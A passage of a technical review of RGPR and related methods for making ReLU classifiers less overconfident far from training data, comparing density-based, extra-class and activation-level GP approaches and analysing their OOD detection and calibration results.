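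The predicted probabilities follow the network's output where p_in is much larger than p_out, and are close to 1/C for every class where p_out is much larger. Both densities are mixtures of 100 Gaussians, and the training procedure keeps every Gaussian in p_out at least twice as wide as the widest in p_in. Far from the data, p_in therefore decays faster than p_out, so the ratio p_in/p_out tends to zero and confidence tends to 1/C, though the class with the highest probability never changes.

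This guarantee is stronger than RGPR's in two ways. The ratio of the densities falls exponentially with the squared distance, while RGPR's shrunken logit falls only as 1/√α. Meinke and Hein can also compute a distance beyond which confidence is within a chosen margin of 1/C, and an upper bound on confidence throughout a ball around a given point.

Meinke and Hein train the network and both mixtures together, so one cannot simply add their method to a finished classifier. Training also requires a large set of outside images. They used 80 Million Tiny Images, which Rashid and colleagues note is no longer available. Prediction takes little computation by comparison, requiring one pass through the network and the distances to 200 centres. The method barely reduces accuracy, with a test error on CIFAR-10 of 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network.

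Rashid and colleagues dispense with density models. Their method, PreLoad, gives the classifier one more class, meaning "none of the others", whose logit is

z_none(x) = w · G(x)² + b

G(x) stands for the features that enter the last layer, the square applies to each feature separately, and all the weights in w are positive. In a ReLU network the ordinary logits grow at most like α, but the extra logit grows like α² whenever the features grow at all. Suppose a feature equals α, the highest ordinary logit is 2α and the extra logit is 0.01α². At α = 10 the ordinary logit is 20 and the extra logit is 1. They are equal at α = 200, and beyond that the extra logit is higher. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, the extra class has the highest probability far away for almost every input.

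With the extra class, the probabilities of the original classes tend to zero instead of 1/C as in RGPR, and the classifier labels the input as belonging to none of them. Prediction takes one pass and one extra logit, which is less computation than any BNN that samples whole networks needs. But the extra class has to be trained on outside images. These experiments used 300,000 of them, with 100 epochs of training from scratch or 10 epochs of fine-tuning. RGPR can work without outside images, and even its noise term needs only shuffled copies of the original images.

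Rashid and colleagues, including Kristiadi, describe detection of nearby unfamiliar inputs as "more of an afterthought" in the 2021 method. That description fits the method's theorems, which cover only the limit far from the training data, but it fits the hidden-layer kernels less well, because they are used to detect such nearby inputs.

### Newer GP methods for trained networks

More recent work has moved the GP inside the network. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) applies a GP to the output of each neuron in a layer of a trained network. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) scale up this idea and call their method GAPA. They replace an activation function such as ReLU with a GP whose prior mean is that function, then condition the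 GP on activations recorded from the training data. The recorded values match the prior mean exactly, so conditioning leaves the mean unchanged and reduces the variance near the data. The network then passes the remaining variance to the logits in a single forward pass.

To keep this affordable, Bergna and colleagues compress the recorded activations into cluster centres and use only the 50 nearest ones for each prediction. Storing the centres is the main cost. Their timings also give an idea of what LLL costs before anyone adds RGPR to it. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-44, a residual network with 44 layers:

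| Method | Preparation (seconds) | Prediction (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | none | 0.76 |
| LLL | 4,980 | 0.96 |
| LLL with a factorised covariance | 58 | 1.97 |
| GAPA | 8 | 2.85 |

GAPA does not give the same guarantee far from the training data. Its radial basis function kernel caps the variance of every activation. In the outer region of a ReLU network, the later layers multiply that variance by fixed factors, so the logit variance stays bounded while the mean logits grow linearly with α. Under the probit formula, which Bergna and colleagues also use, confidence then tends to 1, as it does for a point estimate. GAPA is therefore more overconfident than LLL at points far enough from the data.

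*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses radial basis function and Matérn kernels. Each kernel's variance is constant across inputs, so neither can have the cubic growth that Theorem 4 requires.

### The state of the code

The authors' code for RGPR is public under the permissive MIT licence, but it is a snapshot rather than a maintained package. Ecosyste.ms' *wiseodd/rgpr* (2021), an entry in a catalogue of open-source software, lists the repository's last change as 18 October 2021, three minutes after it was created. The entry reflects the repository as of April 2025.

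Kristiadi also co-developed laplace-torch, a library that turns trained networks into BNNs. His thesis abstract describes it as a tool for Laplace approximations and does not mention RGPR as one of its functions. Adding RGPR by hand takes little code in any library that returns the mean and variance of each logit. The code has to record the activations, compute k(x), and add it to every variance before applying the probit formula.

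## What the experiments show far from the data and near it

Theorem 4 guarantees equal probabilities in the limit, but it doesn't determine how soon confidence falls or how much the added variance worsens predictions on ordinary inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues measured both on image classifiers. They used LeNet for MNIST, and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits). In most of the experiments, the Bayesian neural network that RGPR extends is LLL.

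### Scaled images and scaled noise

To test the limit, Kristiadi and colleagues took 1,000 test images from each dataset and multiplied them by scaling factors α of up to 100. LLL alone never reached equal class probabilities. Its confidence came close on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but stayed far above the ideal 0.1 on MNIST. With RGPR, confidence fell to the ideal value on all four datasets at a small α. The kernels on the hidden layers add variance of their own, which is probably why confidence fell faster than in the one-dimensional example, where it was still 0.72 at α = 100.

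A harsher test used 2,000 images of uniform noise, multiplied by 2,000, and three other BNNs. The Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation (KFL) covers every layer and builds each layer's covariance from two smaller matrices to save computation. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through in its last stage. SVDKL puts a GP on top of the features that a network has learned. Average confidence on the scaled noise, in percent, was:

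| Base method | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with RGPR | SVHN, alone | SVHN, with RGPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFL | 64.5 | 29.9 | 63.4 | 27.5 |
| SWAG | 63.5 | 29.3 | 50.2 | 27.5 |
| SVDKL | 46.4 | 22.0 | 49.1 | 22.1 |

GP-DSCS, which the paper treats as the gold standard here, scored 22.0% and 22.1%.

All the scales σ_l² were 10⁻¹⁰ in this test. At that scale, a kernel applied to raw pixels would add a variance of only 0.07 even at α = 2,000, so most of the effect presumably comes from the standardised activations in the hidden layers.

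### Why 27.5% can mean 10%

The 27.5% confidence is above the ideal of 10% for ten classes, but it is the lowest average that an estimate from ten samples can reach, because each distant sample in effect picks one class at random. The reported confidence equals 10% only if every class comes up exactly once, which happens about once in 2,800 cases. The most frequent class comes up twice in about 40% of cases, three times in 48% and at least four times in 13%, for an average share of 27.5%.

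This calculation is not in the paper, but it matches both SVHN values for KFL and SWAG to the decimal place. For 20 samples the average share is 22.05%, which fits SVDKL with RGPR and GP-DSCS on both datasets. Those two methods probably drew 20 samples, although the paper gives ten for all methods. On CIFAR-10, KFL and SWAG with RGPR are about two points above the floor, so the classes there were nearly, but not exactly, equally probable.

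One way to remove the floor is to stop sampling. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) warn that sampled softmax averages can be "costly and noisy". They replace softmax with either the logistic function or the Gaussian cumulative distribution function, applied to each logit separately, because the average of either function over a Gaussian logit has an accurate formula. In their tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which included Laplace approximations, this gave better uncertainty estimates than sampling. With RGPR, each of these averages would tend to one half far from the data, so the classes would be equally probable there, with no sampling floor.

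Regression involves no softmax, so the kernel's effect shows directly in the error bars. Kristiadi and colleagues applied LLL to a small two-layer network on a standard wine dataset and compared ordinary inputs with random points scaled by 2,000. RGPR raised the average standard deviation from 0.126 to 0.129 on the ordinary inputs and from 24 to 1,949 on the distant ones. With their σ² of 0.001, the DSCS formula predicts about 1,950 for the distant points.

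### Telling unfamiliar images apart

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is closer to practical use. The classifier receives images from its own test set and from other datasets, all with normal pixel values, and accepts those on which its confidence exceeds a threshold. FPR@95 is the share of OOD images it wrongly accepts when the threshold is set so that it accepts 95% of the test-set images, so lower is better. The table gives averages over several OOD datasets, in percent. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks.

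| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 28.2 | 17.8 | 38.9 | 72.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 23.0 | 11.3 | 51.0 | 74.7 |
| GP-DSCS | 27.8 | 19.1 | 46.7 | 69.1 |
| LLL | 24.8 | 15.7 | 29.8 | 69.5 |
| LLL with RGPR, tuned on held-out images | 3.9 | 13.8 | 29.6 | 65.8 |
| LLL with RGPR, tuned with noise images too | 3.6 | 9.6 | 24.2 | 63.0 |

The drop on MNIST from 24.8% to 3.9% is by far the largest, and about 80% of it comes from one kind of image. LLL accepted 99.7% of the uniform noise images, while RGPR accepted none. On the other four datasets in the detailed results, the average falls from 12.3% to 5.9%. Most of that gain comes from the clothes in Fashion-MNIST, where the rate drops from 19.1% to 1.3%. Handwritten letters look more like digits, and for them it barely moves, from 23.3% to 21.9%. (The published averages fit six OOD datasets, although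 the paper says five and lists five. On MNIST, the missing one must have had a rate close to zero.)

RGPR helps much less on photographs. When tuned only on held-out images, it leaves the average for the CIFAR-10 classifier almost unchanged and the rate on CIFAR-100 at 58.2%. CIFAR-100 is the hardest OOD dataset for this classifier because it contains the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10. Tuning with noise images lowers the CIFAR-100 rate to 54.7% and the average to 24.2%, but more than half of the improvement in the average again comes from Fashion-MNIST. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, when RGPR is tuned on held-out images, the gain on the listed datasets comes entirely from uniform noise, where the rate drops from 47.0% to 24.0%. The rate on house numbers rises slightly, from 77.4% to 78.2%.

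Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that RGPR makes LLL better than a deep ensemble. On SVHN, this is true only when RGPR is tuned on noise. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's average is poor in large part because it accepted 86% of the uniform noise. Against CIFAR-100 photographs, the ensemble did about as well as RGPR tuned on held-out images (58.0%).

They also compare RGPR with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class. The comparison uses AUROC, the probability that a random normal image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the OOD data, RGPR tuned with noise reaches 95.8% and the Mahalanobis detector 91.5%. But LLL without the added GP reaches 96.3%, so the advantage comes from LLL.

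### Effects on ordinary predictions

The abstract says that RGPR leaves the BNN's predictive power unaffected near the data. For accuracy this is nearly true, since it changes by at most 0.3 percentage points, on MNIST. Calibration suffers more. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, in percent:

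| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 94.3 | 93.4 | 2.8 |
| LLL with RGPR, tuned on held-out images | 94.4 | 93.1 | 3.6 |
| LLL with RGPR, tuned with noise images too | 94.3 | 85.9 | 12.5 |

The paper says noise tuning leads to "slightly worse calibration", which is hard to reconcile with an ECE more than four times as high. On CIFAR-100, ECE rises from 4.7% to 15.8%.

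The absolute ECE values call for some caution. For LLL on MNIST, the paper reports an ECE of 14.0%, an accuracy of 99.4% and an average confidence of 97.4%. Under the usual definition, which weights each group of predictions by its size, ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the average shortfall of confidence from 100%, a total of 3.2% here. The paper probably uses another version, perhaps one that weights all groups equally. The average confidences support the same conclusion without ECE. After noise tuning, the CIFAR-10 classifier is right 94.3% of the time, but its average confidence is only 85.9%.

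Lower confidence can help when the images get worse. On rotated MNIST digits, RGPR improved on LLL, especially with noise tuning. On CIFAR-10 photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, LLL was right 73.9% of the time with an average confidence of 80.0%. RGPR with noise tuning lowered average confidence to 71.7%, closer to the accuracy, but ECE rose from 8.0% to 9.5%.

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the conflict to the small number of settings. Each layer has a single scale, which multiplies the variance of familiar and unfamiliar images alike. Suppose the cubed activations of an unfamiliar image are on average twice those of a training image. Its kernel variance is then twice as large at any scale, so a scale that raises it to 4 also raises the training image's variance to 2. The conflict gets worse as the unfamiliar images get closer to the training data.

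Tuning with ImageNet photographs instead of noise raises ECE on CIFAR-10 further, from 12.5% to 20.3%. FPR@95 falls on SVHN (from 9.6% to 7.3%) and CIFAR-100 (from 63.0% to 61.0%), consistent with the main text's claim that detection improves in return. On CIFAR-10, however, FPR@95 rises from 24.2% to 39.5%, which is worse than LLL with no GP.

A similar conflict arises with other methods. Outlier Exposure trains a network to give every class equal probability on images from outside the dataset. It raised expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100 from 8.1% to 25.0%, in measurements the paper repeats from its authors' 2020 work.

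In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) argue that a good classifier needs some bias towards equal probabilities where data are scarce. If s out of N observations belong to one of two classes, a simple Bayesian estimate of that class's probability is (s + a)/(N + 2a), where a is the strength of the prior. After one observation of the class, a = 0 gives a probability of 1, while a = 1 gives two thirds. After 900 out of 1,000, a = 1 gives 0.899 instead of 0.900, so the bias hardly matters where data are plentiful. RGPR cannot adapt in this way because its variance depends on how far the activations are from their average, regardless of how many training examples are nearby. It therefore also lowers confidence on familiar images with unusual activations.

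### Are such distances realistic?

Rashid and colleagues, who scale images by a factor of 10,000 in their own tests, acknowledge that scaled images are no longer valid images. The OOD results above are therefore a better guide to how the method handles photographs than the results on scaled noise.

But a network can be extremely confident on meaningless input without extreme scaling. The uniform noise in the MNIST test has pixel values between 0 and 1, and as a vector it is less than twice as long as a typical digit. The plain network's average confidence on this noise was 100.0%, and LLL's was 95.7%. RGPR's was 15.1%, about what 100 samples would give if all ten digits were equally probable.

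Some inputs, such as time, also have no natural upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) covers models that predict a disease score from brain scans and time. It starts from the same result about overconfident ReLU classifiers and finds, on synthetic and real data, that predictions can reach their limiting behaviour within a few years of the last available observations. Only time grows here, while Theorem 4 scales every component of the input, but the argument still works because one growing component is enough to make the DSCS kernel's variance grow cubically.

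### Near-data detection as "an afterthought"

Rashid and colleagues' "afterthought" remark fits the results for photographs better than those for digits. Their extra-class method, PreLoad, lowered the average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.1% for a plain network to 6.0%. RGPR with noise tuning lowered it from 38.9% to 24.2%, and LLL alone accounts for 9.1 of those 14.7 points. The comparison is rough because the networks and test sets differ. PreLoad was also trained on outside images, whereas RGPR only adjusted its scales.

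Detecting nearby OOD data well does not ensure sensible behaviour far from the training data. In the same experiments, Outlier Exposure accepted only 11.7% of nearby OOD images on CIFAR-10 but 100% of the noise images scaled by 10,000. An earlier extra-class method, which Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig published in 2022, accepted 5.7% of the nearby images and 20% of the scaled noise, with large differences between training runs. PreLoad accepted none of the scaled noise. A classifier that may receive both kinds of input therefore needs a guarantee far from the data as well as good detection nearby.

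### Bayesian OOD detection since 2021

LeNet and ResNet-18 are small networks by current standards, and scores from 2021 are weak evidence of which detector is best today. More recent evaluations still find a conflict between detecting OOD data and predicting normal data well. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares ordinary deep ensembles with ensembles of BNNs. When the ensembles are small, those made of BNNs detect OOD data and predict normal data better. With 10 or 20 members, they still detect OOD data better but predict normal data worse. Which approximation detects best depends on the dataset and the model.

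Grefsrud and colleagues tested six probabilistic classifiers on three synthetic two-class datasets. All were reasonably well calibrated on normal test data, but none of the four deep-learning methods (two kinds of ensemble, evidential deep learning and Monte Carlo dropout) consistently gave higher uncertainty on out-of-distribution data. The researchers did not test a Laplace approximation, and they warn against generalising beyond their datasets and methods.

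Miani (2026) is blunter, writing in the doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* that Bayesian deep learning at scale "over-promises but under-delivers". Learning a distribution over the weights takes more computation than learning a single setting, and distributions simple enough to keep the computation low often bring little benefit. Miani's alternative assigns zero variance to directions in weight space that would alter the predictions on the training data, and a variance of one to all others. This achieved state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection on large models.

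Like RGPR, the method adds uncertainty without changing predictions on the training data, but it uses the network's existing weights. In a linearised ReLU network, confidence far from the data therefore generally levels off above 1/C, as it does for other BNNs.
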